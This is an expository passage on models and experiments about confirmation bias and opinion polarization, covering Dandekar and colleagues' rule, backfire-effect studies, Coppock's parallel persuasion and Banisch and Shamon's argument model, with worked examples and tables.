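Social scientists often blame polarization on homophily, the tendency to mix with people like oneself. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with a network of two groups of equal size. Everyone in one group starts at the same opinion above ½, and everyone in the other starts equally far below it. Each person knows h times as many people in their own group as in the other, with h greater than 1. People give no separate weight to their own opinion, so it affects their updating only through the bias.

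Suppose the groups are at x and 1 − x, both close to ½. If we work through one round of the rule, the gap between the groups is multiplied by approximately

b + (h − 1) ÷ (h + 1)

Under averaging b is 0, so the multiplier is below 1 however large h is. If people know 99 times as many people in their own group, the gap still shrinks by 2% per round. With some bias the multiplier can exceed 1, which happens when b is greater than 2 ÷ (h + 1). For h = 3 and starting opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule gives these results:

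| b | Multiplier for a small gap | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 0.5 | both groups at 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | both groups at 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 and 0 |

Dandekar and colleagues prove that if b is at least 1, the groups always go to opposite extremes, even when homophily is slight. If b is between 2 ÷ (h + 1) and 1, they settle into a lasting disagreement, which may be larger or smaller than their initial one. If b is below that range, they agree. Homophily therefore helps determine whether the groups agree when b is below 1. Members of a real group don't all start with the same opinion, but the proof extends to mixed groups if b is at least 1 and the groups start far enough apart.

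They also prove more broadly that averaging never increases disagreement in any connected network. This result depends on how they measure disagreement, which is to square the difference in opinion between each pair of linked people, multiply it by the strength of the link, and add up the results. Suppose four people stand in a row, each linked to their neighbours, with opinions of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two at the ends never change their minds. The two in the middle start out in agreement, but because they give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour, they settle at 0.67 and 0.33. With links of equal strength, disagreement falls from 0.50 to 0.33. But if we add up the squared differences for all six pairs, linked or not, disagreement rises from 2.00 to 2.22.

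Dandekar and colleagues recognize that a single round of averaging can increase this second measure, but note that averaging usually ends in consensus. Opinions don't reach consensus when some people are completely stubborn. A safer conclusion is that averaging can't produce opinions more extreme than the ones a population already has. Homophily and stubborn extremists can move moderate people's opinions further apart, but some other process has to create the extremists.

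A small change to the biased rule removes its power to create them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people take unwelcome evidence more seriously when it comes from a "surprising validator", someone who otherwise resembles them. In Dandekar and colleagues' version, Vera first decides how similar Karl is. With b at 1, his weight is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. She then averages with his whole opinion instead of sorting it into agreeable and disagreeable parts, and moves to

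(0.7 + 0.38 × 0.2) ÷ 1.38 = 0.56

The neutral source moves her down to 0.63, whereas the original rule left her at 0.70. She still favours people who resemble her, but her new opinion is always an average of opinions people already hold.

Bounded confidence and Alvim and colleagues' rule can't explain how moderates become extremists, because both apply the bias to a whole opinion. The rules described earlier that let people drop contacts have the same limit if people then average their opinions with those of their remaining contacts. To explain the shift to extremism, a modeller has to make people selective about content. Dandekar and colleagues do this by splitting each opinion in two, and Sven Banisch and Hawal Shamon do it by having people judge individual arguments.

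### Biased choices and outside sources

The same distinction matters for recommendations. Dandekar and colleagues imagine a shop that sells red and blue books, in which a reader's opinion is the share of their books that are red. Suppose 60% of a reader's books and 55% of the shop's recommendations are red. A reader who is equally likely to accept either colour will buy 55% red books and become slightly more moderate. A biased reader, who accepts a red book with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.4, will buy 65% red books and become more extreme.

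Dandekar and colleagues analysed three simplified recommendation algorithms. Two start from a random book the reader owns and recommend a similar one, and these polarize only biased readers. The third recommends whichever book scores highest for that reader. This polarizes even unbiased readers, because a reader whose books are 60% red gets only red recommendations.

People can also filter messages without choosing what they receive. Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape*, describe people who weigh a reassuring forecast of some disaster against an alarming one. They update in two steps:

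1. Calculate the weight that Bayes' rule would give the reassuring forecast after the latest message.
2. Move only part of the way there. When the bias is at full strength, the fraction of the move that they skip equals the weight they give to the forecast that the message contradicts.

Suppose the forecasts put the chance of disaster at 10% and 90%, and someone gives the reassuring one a weight of 0.7. Under Bayes' rule, a warning would lower this weight to 0.21, but the person makes only 30% of that change and ends up at 0.55. A reassuring message then raises the weight to 0.75. The two equally strong messages should have cancelled out, but they leave the person slightly more complacent.

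When the people in this model hear only from each other, they usually reach consensus, but strong confirmation bias polarizes them. Giachini and colleagues also simulated lobbyists with limited budgets. One well-funded lobbyist could win over a population that was fairly open to new information, while two opposed lobbyists could keep opinions swinging. Lobbyists did better by saving their messages for the end when they had more influence than peers, and by sending them early when peers had more.

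Abedinzadeh and Akyol (2026), in *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, apply the bias only to outside sources such as media outlets and podcasts. They assume that people's ties to friends and colleagues don't depend much on day-to-day differences of opinion. Each person has opinions on several related topics, and a fixed "innate" opinion on each. In simplified form,

new opinion = [1 − a × (1 + c)] × innate opinion + a × peers' opinion + a × c × source's opinion

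where a is how open the person is to influence and c is how much attention they pay to the source. Peers' opinions on one topic can also affect the person's view of another. Attention falls steadily as the mismatch between the person and the source grows, and the mismatch covers all the topics.

Suppose a teenager's innate position on cannabis is 0.3, where 0 is no use and 1 is regular use. Her friends are at 0.5, a is 0.5, and a health campaign recommends 0. Let c be 0.8 × (1 − mismatch). If the mismatch is 0.25, c is 0.6 and she moves to 0.31. If the campaign gives the same advice about cannabis but its views on alcohol and smoking are so far from hers that the mismatch is 0.75, c is 0.2 and she moves to 0.37.

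Abedinzadeh and Akyol prove that if outside influence is weak enough, opinions settle into a single final pattern, whatever opinions people express at first. People may still disagree in that pattern, because their innate opinions keep pulling them apart. Abedinzadeh and Akyol also tried replacing the gradual decline in attention with a threshold. In an example with three people and two topics, some thresholds made one person's opinions cycle forever, which never happened with the gradual rule.

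They then applied the gradual rule to a friendship network of 41 young women from a study of teenagers' lifestyles, and searched for the message that would most reduce average cannabis use.

| Who hears the campaign | Best message on other topics | Change in cannabis use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | +14% |
| Everyone, without bias | Avoid alcohol and smoking | −40% |
| Everyone, with bias | Alcohol once or twice a year is acceptable | −24% |
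| Four people, with bias | Weekly alcohol and occasional smoking are acceptable | −9% |

The bias weakens the campaign and also changes the best message, because a source that tolerates some drinking keeps the attention of people who drink. Abedinzadeh and Akyol describe the simulation as illustrative, because they set its parameters by rules of thumb. The case for tolerance also depends on their assumption that disagreement about alcohol makes people ignore advice about cannabis. Testing that assumption would require data on how teenagers respond to such messages.

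## Do people handle evidence as the confirmation-bias rules say?

People only sometimes handle evidence as the confirmation-bias rules say. They judge evidence against their views to be weaker than evidence for them, and they tend to prefer sources that agree with them. But when experimenters randomly assign people evidence to read, people on both sides of an issue usually move in the direction the evidence supports. This counts against rules in which committed people move away from contrary evidence, but not against rules in which they merely give it less weight, which can still drive people apart.

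### Four predictions

"Confirmation bias" can mean that people choose sources they agree with, rate evidence against their views as weaker, change their views less in response to it, or move away from the position it supports. Starnini and colleagues similarly treat biased assimilation, distancing and a bias towards similar people as separate mechanisms. Different rules assume different behaviours, and evidence for one behaviour isn't evidence for the others.

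| Prediction | Rules that depend on it |
|---|---|
| People choose agreeable sources | Chen and colleagues' changing weights; Dandekar and colleagues' biased book buyers |
| People rate disagreeable evidence as weaker | Fryer and colleagues' rule, for unclear evidence |
| People move less in response to disagreeable evidence | Bounded confidence; Alvim and colleagues; Giachini and colleagues |
| People move away from the position it supports | Dandekar and colleagues with b above 1, for strong believers; Allahverdyan and Galstyan with w above 1 |

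Rabin and Schrag's rule can make some people backfire without producing a backfire on average. Suppose 100 teachers who favour Bart each receive a signal that supports Marta, and q, the probability of misreading such a signal, is 0.17, as in the Rotterdam experiment. About 83 of them read it correctly and move one step towards Marta, while 17 misread it and move one step towards Bart. The average teacher moves 0.66 of a step towards Marta, so an experiment that compared averages would find no backfire. The average moves the wrong way only if q is above ½. The threshold for permanent error is always below ½, so people can become stuck in a false belief without any backfire on average.

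### The death-penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) argues that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty whose views were strong and consistent.

Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For each study, students first read a short summary of the result, then a fuller account with criticisms and replies. On scales from −8 to +8, they rated how convincing the study was and how their own views had changed.

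The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment, and their online appendix reprints the original results.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support after the summary: deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
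| Reported change in support after the summary: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change in support after the details: deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change in support after the details: no deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After reading only the summaries, both sides reported moving in the direction of the evidence. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents less supportive, whichever study they had read. Over both studies, the average reported change was +1.5 for supporters and −1.7 for opponents. This result made the experiment famous and inspired Dandekar and colleagues' rule.

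The researchers asked students how their views had changed, instead of measuring those views before and after. A supporter who was at 6 on a seven-point scale both times might still report a change of +1.5, because they had just found several faults in the opposing study and felt more convinced. The experiment also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the mixed evidence caused the reported changes or whether thinking about the death penalty for that long would have had the same effect.

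In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous found a similar pattern in reactions to technological accidents that did not become disasters. Supporters of a technology focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the failure that had made them necessary. Both sides became more confident in their positions. Such an accident is evidence both that the technology can fail and that its safeguards can work, so people can disagree about its meaning without either side getting the facts wrong.

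### Measuring the change directly

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies of people reading essays on controversial issues. People clearly favoured the essays on their own side, and those who favoured them more also reported more change in their opinions. On capital punishment, the reported changes were in opposite directions. But according to Guess and Coppock's appendix, when replications of the 1979 study measured opinions before and after instead, none found that mixed evidence moved people's opinions further apart.

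In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguished people with moderate opinions becoming extreme from people with no opinion forming a moderate one, two changes that researchers had counted together. The second change increases the spread of opinions but hardly shows bias. Kuhn and Lao found that the first happens, though not often. They also suggest that thinking about the topic may affect opinions more than the evidence does.

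Guess and Coppock gave 118 people the same pair of conflicting studies used in 1979, with small updates, and replicated the old results. Death penalty supporters rated the study that found deterrence 4.1 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters reported that their support for the death penalty had changed by +2.6, and opponents reported a change of −3.1. However, when Guess and Coppock measured the change directly in the same people, they got different results.

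They also had the comparison group that the original lacked, another 112 people who read two studies that had found no clear pattern. If mixed evidence causes divergence, it should raise support among supporters and lower it among opponents, relative to this group. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.19 points higher among supporters who read mixed evidence, but it was also 0.06 points higher among opponents. Belief in deterrence was 0.28 points higher among supporters and 0.30 points higher among opponents. So both sides moved the same way, if they moved at all. The samples were small, and given the published standard errors, the gap in support could have widened by as much as half a point. But these results don't resemble the dramatic split that people reported.

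Studies disagree on whether people become more extreme after reading conflicting arguments. Banisch and Shamon, whose own experiment comes later, list several other studies in which people did, including one by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge from 2006, and about as many in which people didn't. They note that the studies' methods differ too much for anyone to explain why the results differ.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

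Mixed evidence gives each side something to like. A stricter test is whether people move away from evidence that supports only the other side.

In 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had 130 students read a news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the story added a correction saying that inspectors had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who didn't read it. Among everyone else, the correction lowered the figure from 22% to 13%.

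The result depended on only 33 conservative students. When Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006 with a simpler story and question, the correction worked on conservatives. A correction about whether tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire among conservatives, while a correction about stem-cell research had no clear effect on liberals. These mixed results appeared in the 2010 article that made the "backfire effect" famous.

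Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested many more corrections. Poynter (2016), a journalism organization, described an early version with 8,100 people and 36 topics, in which the only backfire concerned Iraq's weapons. The finished study, with more than 10,000 people and 52 topics, found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved people's factual beliefs on 85% of issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives.

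Nyhan has changed his view too. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that researchers and journalists exaggerated how general the backfire effect was. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

These studies mostly concern facts, and someone can accept that Iraq had no such weapons without changing their mind about the war. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that also covered opinions about policy. They defined backfire as occurring when a person who reads evidence for a policy supports it less than they would have without that evidence, or when a person who reads evidence against it supports it more.

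- **Gun control.** About ten days after the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016, 2,122 people from a nationally representative American sample saw graphs in which strict gun laws went with either fewer gun deaths or more, or saw nothing.
- **Minimum wage.** Online participants watched two videos, which could both be for a higher minimum wage, both against it, or one of each. Some watched neutral videos instead.
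- **Death penalty.** Online participants read two studies in one of six combinations, including the mixed pair used in 1979. According to the paper's *Errata*, 686 people took part in this experiment and 1,169 in the one on the minimum wage.

The effects below are adjusted for people's earlier answers, where available, and for characteristics such as age and education. For the death penalty, they are the effect of one study.

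| Measure | Evidence for: supporters | Evidence for: opponents | Evidence against: supporters | Evidence against: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +1 | +2 | −7 | −3 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars an hour) | +1.40 | +0.60 | −1.70 | −0.70 |
| Favours a higher minimum wage (1 to 7) | +0.35 | +0.77 | −0.48 | −0.13 |
| Favours the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
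| Believes the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.12 | +0.31 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

Every effect in the table is in the direction of the evidence, though several are too small to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock also combined four questions about gun policy into one index, on which supporters of gun control became very slightly more supportive after seeing evidence against it. Overall, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign and 11 were statistically significant.

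Averages can hide people who backfire, as in the example of the 100 teachers. Guess and Coppock therefore checked whether evidence increased the spread of opinions, as it should if people move in opposite directions. The spread didn't grow in the gun-control experiment, and it didn't reliably grow in the death-penalty experiment. It did grow in one comparison in the minimum-wage experiment. Backfire could have caused this, but so could some people moving far toward the evidence while others didn't move. The results therefore rule out common backfire more firmly than they rule out a small q.

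### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021 draft), Alexander Coppock uses many such experiments to argue that people from opposing groups respond to evidence and arguments in the same direction and by about the same amount. A given message shifts both Democrats and Republicans a little, but they remain far apart. Reading an opinion piece or watching an advertisement typically changes support for a policy by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. After ten days, a third to a half of the effect remains.

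In one of Coppock's examples, he and two colleagues randomly chose who would read an article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax. They then asked everyone how much they favoured such a tax, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of reading the article | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online participants | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

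The senator persuaded people in both parties. Among the online participants, 80% of the effect on Republicans and 58% of the effect on Democrats remained ten days later. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five such articles in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. The articles moved readers by about half a point on average for at least a month.

The second half of Coppock's claim, that both groups move by about the same amount, fits this example less well. Democrats moved about half as far as Republicans in both samples, and among the online participants the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock describes such differences as mild and says they rarely matter politically, but a model in which people give unwelcome evidence half its proper weight would predict a very similar result. The article also identified its author as a Republican, so Democrats may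 have discounted it because of who wrote it as well as what it said.

On most measures in Guess and Coppock's table, people moved further in response to evidence against their own position than to evidence for it. This seems to be the opposite of confirmation bias, but it doesn't mean that people gave opposing evidence more weight, because those who already agree have little room to move. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw a video from each side averaged 6.3 out of 7. On the question about dollars, which left more room, supporters moved further than opponents whichever videos they saw.

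Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a study should multiply everyone's odds by 3. A believer at 90% accepts it fully and rises to 96%. A doubter at 10% discounts it, multiplies their odds by only 2, and rises to 18%. The doubter gives the study less weight but moves 8 points, while the believer moves 6. To find out whether people underweight disagreeable evidence, researchers would need to compare the factors by which people multiply their odds, or compare people who start equally far from 50%.

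Coppock limits the claim to facts and arguments. Messages about which groups hold which positions can have opposite effects on members of opposing parties. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for instance, Republicans usually come to like it more and Democrats less. This is closer to repulsion from disliked people than to backfire.

### Rejecting an argument and moving anyway

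Guess and Coppock's participants rated studies that supported their own side as far more convincing, yet the evidence shifted both sides' views in the same direction. Coppock argues that theorists have mistaken people's feelings about a message for its effect on them. Someone can dislike an argument, call it weak and still be a little less sure of their own view afterwards.

Under Bayes' rule, a low rating doesn't imply backfire. Suppose Gita thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Neil thinks there is a 20% chance. They read a study that found deterrence and deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Gita accepts it, but Neil finds fault with it and gives it only 1.5. They then read an equally good study with the opposite result, which should divide their odds by 3. Neil accepts it, but Gita finds fault with it and divides her odds by only 1.5.

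| | Gita | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% |
| After the study finding deterrence | 92% | 27% |
| After the study finding the opposite | 89% | 11% |

Each study moves both of them in the direction it supports. Discounting a study only shrinks its effect, and even if Neil rejected one completely, he would stay at 20%. A study supporting deterrence would lower his belief in it only if he took the study as evidence *against* deterrence.

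Yet Gita and Neil finish further apart than they started, because each gave full weight to a different study. So experiments that present evidence from only one side can produce parallel persuasion every time, even if balanced evidence would drive the same people apart. The comparison between mixed and inconclusive studies tests this more directly, and it showed no sign of divergence. That is some reason to think either the discounts are small or people's ratings mostly express approval, but it isn't conclusive, because only about a hundred people read each pair of studies.

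### Unequal weights in the laboratory

It is hard to measure how much weight people give to evidence about political questions, because nobody knows how much weight it deserves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using simple judgments in which they control the strength of the evidence.

In 2018, Bharath Chandra Talluri and colleagues showed people two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and asked them to estimate the average direction of both. On some trials, people first had to say which side of a reference line the first cloud was moving towards. The second cloud then influenced the final estimate more if it fitted that choice than if it conflicted, though people still used the conflicting evidence. As in Wason's number puzzle, people had no stake in the answer.

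In 2020, Andreas Kappes and colleagues found a related asymmetry in how people use someone else's confidence. Participants judged whether a house would cost more or less than a stated price and bet money on their answer. They then saw a partner's answer and stake, and could change their own stake. When the partner agreed, participants raised their stake more if the partner had bet more. When the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's stake made little difference.

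Ignoring how sure an opponent is has different effects from giving all disagreement too little weight. Suppose Nora thinks a house costs more than the stated price, and two colleagues disagree. One is guessing, and the other has just seen the bill of sale. Someone who gives all disagreement half its proper weight would still listen much more to the second colleague, but someone who ignores opponents' confidence would treat the two almost alike and so miss the disagreements that matter most. None of the group rules that represent an opinion as a single number can describe this.

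Both experiments support the third prediction, that people change their beliefs less in response to disagreeable evidence. Learning experiments have found similar differences, but some of these can arise without any motive to protect a belief. They also don't measure how large the bias would be for a belief that someone has argued about for years.

### Choosing agreeable sources

People who respond to evidence in parallel could still drift apart if they see different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% on a claim and judge messages without bias. For both, each message for the claim multiplies their odds by 1.2, and each message against it divides them by 1.2. One chooses sources that supply 14 messages for the claim and 6 against, and the other chooses the reverse. After 20 messages, the first person's odds are 1.2⁸, or 4.3, which is a probability of 81%, and the second person is at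 19%. Coppock suggests that exposure to different messages, along with group cues, is a main reason why groups disagree.

A 2009 review by William Hart and colleagues gives the standard estimate of how strongly people prefer agreeable information. It combined 91 studies in which nearly 8,000 participants could choose between information that supported their views or behaviour and information that challenged them. The average preference was d = 0.36, about the size of a typical effect in social psychology. It was stronger when people held their view with conviction and weaker when they were confident in it, which fits the idea that people seek agreeable information to defend a view that feels threatened. People preferred disagreeable information when it was useful for a current goal, a reversal that the fixed bias in most of the models can't represent.

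Most of those studies offered people a short list of items to choose from, whereas social media sites choose much of what people see. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on these sites, reports that users engage more with content that confirms their views. It also warns that ranking algorithms may strengthen this pattern, and that records of behaviour reveal little about people's motives.

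Ranking can make a reader's preference for agreeable posts look stronger than it is. Suppose a reader opens 60% of the agreeable posts they see and 40% of the disagreeable ones. If the site shows equal numbers of each, 60% of the posts the reader opens are agreeable. If the site then matches its feed to this behaviour, 60% of the posts it shows are agreeable, and the agreeable share of opened posts rises to 69%, because (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69. A researcher who saw only which posts the reader opened would overestimate the preference, which hasn't changed.

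Two field experiments in 2020 tested whether changing what people see changes their political views. During the American election campaign, Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on an experiment with more than 23,000 users, and for some of them cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. These users saw more from the other side, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for a month. These viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their opinions became more moderate.

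The two results may differ because replacing someone's main source of news is a much larger change than adjusting a feed. Neither result supports backfire, since people who saw more from the other side didn't become more hostile to it. But together they suggest that small changes in exposure have modest effects at most, so the example with 20 messages probably overstates the effect. In that example every message has a lasting effect, whereas persuasion usually fades within days.

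### Fitting a rule to arguments about energy

Few of these experiments estimate the parameters of an update rule. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) estimates them using data from a 2017 experiment by Shamon and colleagues. In it, 1,078 people in Germany gave their opinions of six ways of generating electricity, such as coal and onshore wind. Each person then read seven arguments for one of them and seven against it, rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their opinions again.

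People showed the familiar pattern of rating arguments that supported their opinion of a technology as more persuasive than arguments that contradicted it. The difference was largest among those with the strongest opinions.

In Banisch and Shamon's model, there are four arguments for a technology and four against. A person's opinion o is the number of favourable arguments they accept minus the number of unfavourable ones, which gives a scale from −4 to +4. On hearing an argument they don't already accept, the person adopts it with probability

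- 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βo)) if it is favourable
- 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βo)) if it is unfavourable

The number β measures the strength of the bias. The rule has the same form as the chance of changing a belief in the energy models. Its justification is also similar, because people find an argument appealing to the extent that accepting it makes their arguments fit their overall opinion better. The rule could therefore describe either confirmation bias or the reduction of dissonance.

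Suppose Jonas accepts three arguments for wind power and one against, so his opinion is +2. When he hears all eight arguments, four on each side, he can gain one more favourable argument but three more unfavourable ones.

| β | Chance of adopting a favourable argument | Chance of adopting an unfavourable one | Expected change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 − 3 × 0.50 = −1.00 |
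| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 17% | +0.33 |

Balanced arguments have two opposing effects on Jonas. They expose him to more new arguments from the other side, which makes him more moderate, but he filters them in favour of his own side, which makes him more extreme. If we average over all the combinations of arguments that could lie behind an opinion, the expected change is

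2 × tanh(βo ÷ 2) − o ÷ 2

For opinions near zero, this is approximately (β − ½) × o. A slight leaning shrinks if β is below ½ and grows if β is above it. This could explain why experiments with balanced arguments get different results. The same bias exists in all of them, but it may be strong enough to make people more extreme only on some topics.

Banisch and Shamon found that a β of about 0.5 fitted the opinion changes best. For gas and biomass it was clearly below 0.5, and for coal, solar and both kinds of wind power it was slightly above. They speculate that the values differ because Germans have argued about coal, wind and solar power for much longer than about gas and biomass.

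The β estimate of about 0.5 mostly reflects how little people's opinions changed. At that value, Jonas would be expected to move only 0.08 points. In the model, an unbiased person adopts half of all the new arguments they hear, which would move Jonas a full point. If he were unbiased but took in only one argument in ten, he would move 0.1 points, which we could hardly distinguish from the effect of a moderate bias. People who already knew the arguments, or read them carelessly, would behave this way. Banisch and Shamon acknowledge that they have found the best version of their model, not the best possible model. They also fit one β to everybody, so a mixture of very biased and unbiased people could produce the same estimate.

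The persuasiveness ratings are separate evidence that people judged the arguments unequally. But Guess and Coppock's replication shows that we can't infer from unequal ratings how unequally people adopt arguments. Letting the adoption rate vary as well as β would make the model less likely to classify unbiased people as biased. Adding a comparison group that gave its opinions twice without reading anything would also help.

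### From arguments to groups

Banisch and Shamon also put their rule into a simulated population. In each round, everyone is paired at random. One member of each pair picks an argument and says whether they accept it, and the other adopts that judgment with a probability that depends on β.

| β | What happens to the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | Slow agreement, usually on a moderate opinion |
| About 0.1 to 0.5 | Quick agreement on an extreme opinion |
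| Above 0.5 | Two extreme camps become possible, and eventually one wins by chance |
| Above 0.8 | Two camps form almost every time |

Without bias, groups of 100 took about 5,000 rounds on average to agree, but they took fewer than 500 when the strength of the bias, β, was 0.25 or more. A weak bias thus helps a group agree sooner, though not necessarily on the right answer. With β at 1.2, a simulated population of 1,078 stayed divided for more than 10,000 rounds.

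The people in this model talk to everybody equally and never move away from opponents, so biased judgment of arguments is enough to divide them. If they also prefer to talk to people like themselves, a weaker bias is enough. Banisch and Shamon point out that in an earlier argument model, by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache, a strong preference for similar people could divide a population with no bias at all. This contradicts Dandekar and colleagues' conclusion that mixing with similar people isn't enough. The results differ because people average their opinions in Dandekar and colleagues' model but exchange arguments in Mäs and Flache's. Suppose two people each accept two arguments for wind power and none against, with no argument in common, so both are at +2. Averaging their opinions leaves them there, but if they tell each other their arguments and accept them, both move to +4. Exchanging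 arguments can therefore make people more extreme than anyone was at the start, which averaging cannot do.

The estimated β is so close to the threshold of ½ that small errors in it change what the model predicts for a group. Taken literally, the estimates imply that Germans discussing biomass would agree quickly, while those discussing coal could split into lasting camps. Researchers could test this by having groups discuss each technology and recording which arguments members accept before and after. The experiment would also show whether people adopt arguments from a real opponent as readily as from a questionnaire.

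## Could unbiased reasoning produce the same behaviour?

Sound reasoning could produce much of the behaviour that psychologists call confirmation bias. Anyone who is fairly sure of something should be suspicious of a source that denies it, and people with different background beliefs can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. But in an experiment designed so that prior beliefs shouldn't matter, people still trusted welcome news more than unwelcome news. A real bias can be useful, though, because it stops people from giving up on a good option after a little bad luck.

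### Distrusting a source that disagrees

Suppose Paula is 80% sure that a bridge is safe, and a source she knows nothing about says it isn't. She thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. Before the denial there were four possibilities:

| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance of a denial | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge safe, source reliable | 40% | 10% | 4% |
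| Bridge safe, source guessing | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Bridge unsafe, source reliable | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Bridge unsafe, source guessing | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The products add up to 38%. Cases where the bridge is safe make up 24 of those 38 percentage points, so Paula's belief that it is safe falls to 63%. Cases where the source is reliable make up 13 of the 38, so her trust in it falls from 50% to 34%. If the source had agreed with her, her trust would have risen to 60%.

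Raj, who was initially only 20% sure that the bridge was safe, hears the same denial. His belief falls to 10% and his trust in the source rises to 60%. Paula and Raj now disagree about the source. If it makes a claim about another bridge, Raj should give that claim a likelihood ratio of 2.8 and Paula should give it 1.8, even though neither of them is biased. Finding that people think poorly of sources that contradict them is therefore not enough to show that they are biased.

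Beliefs that move away from the evidence are harder to explain. Paula and Raj both became less sure that the bridge was safe. A denial would make Paula *more* confident only if she thought the source was wrong more often than right. If she thought the source was either reliable or a liar who is right only 5% of the time, its average accuracy would be 47.5%, and the denial would raise her belief to 82%.

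*Rational Irrationality* fits a Bayesian model to Australians' and Americans' reactions to the scientific consensus on climate change. Among Americans who strongly supported free markets, hearing about the consensus lowered acceptance of human-caused warming. In the fitted model, this drop comes from a small number of people who actively distrust climate scientists. Given that distrust, their reaction is consistent with Bayes' rule, though the distrust itself may or may not have been justified.

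### When should the same evidence drive people apart?

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a general result about when unbiased people can move in opposite directions from the same evidence. It introduces the result with an example in which two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

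They consider people who agree about how everything works, including how likely each piece of evidence would be in each situation, and differ only in how likely they think the background facts are. If background facts can affect the evidence only through the disputed claim, as with Ruth and Sam, who read the same study of a food additive, these people's beliefs about the claim must move in the same direction. If some background fact also affects the evidence by another route, as the colour of Smith's pieces does, their beliefs can move in opposite directions.

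Jern and colleagues apply this to the death-penalty experiment. In their model, the background fact is whether most experts believe that the death penalty deters murder. If the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the correct conclusion. If they are wrong, their preconceptions distort the research, and studies are equally likely to support either conclusion. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does, so he also thinks that most experts probably disagree with him.

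| | Alice's belief in deterrence | Bob's belief in deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% |
| After a study finding no deterrence | 67% | 7% |
| After a second study, finding deterrence | 88% | 12% |

Each study moves both Alice and Bob in the direction it supports, yet they finish further apart. The studies are more likely to contradict each other if the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each think that the experts disagree with them. Seeing the contradiction therefore makes each more confident in their own view.

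Jern and colleagues claim only that the published results can't rule out this explanation, not that the students actually reasoned this way. The explanation also requires students on both sides to have believed that most experts disagreed with them, which nobody asked them about. Later experiments that measured opinions directly mostly found that mixed evidence didn't make them diverge, so there may be little divergence to explain.

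The same method can account for backfire. In the 1975 study of Christians who read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, believers became more certain that he was, and sceptics became less certain. Jern and colleagues suppose that people with a Christian worldview expect challenges to their faith if Christianity is true, and that people with a secular worldview don't. With the probabilities they chose, such a challenge raises a believer's confidence in Christianity from 82% to 87% and lowers a sceptic's from 18% to 14%.

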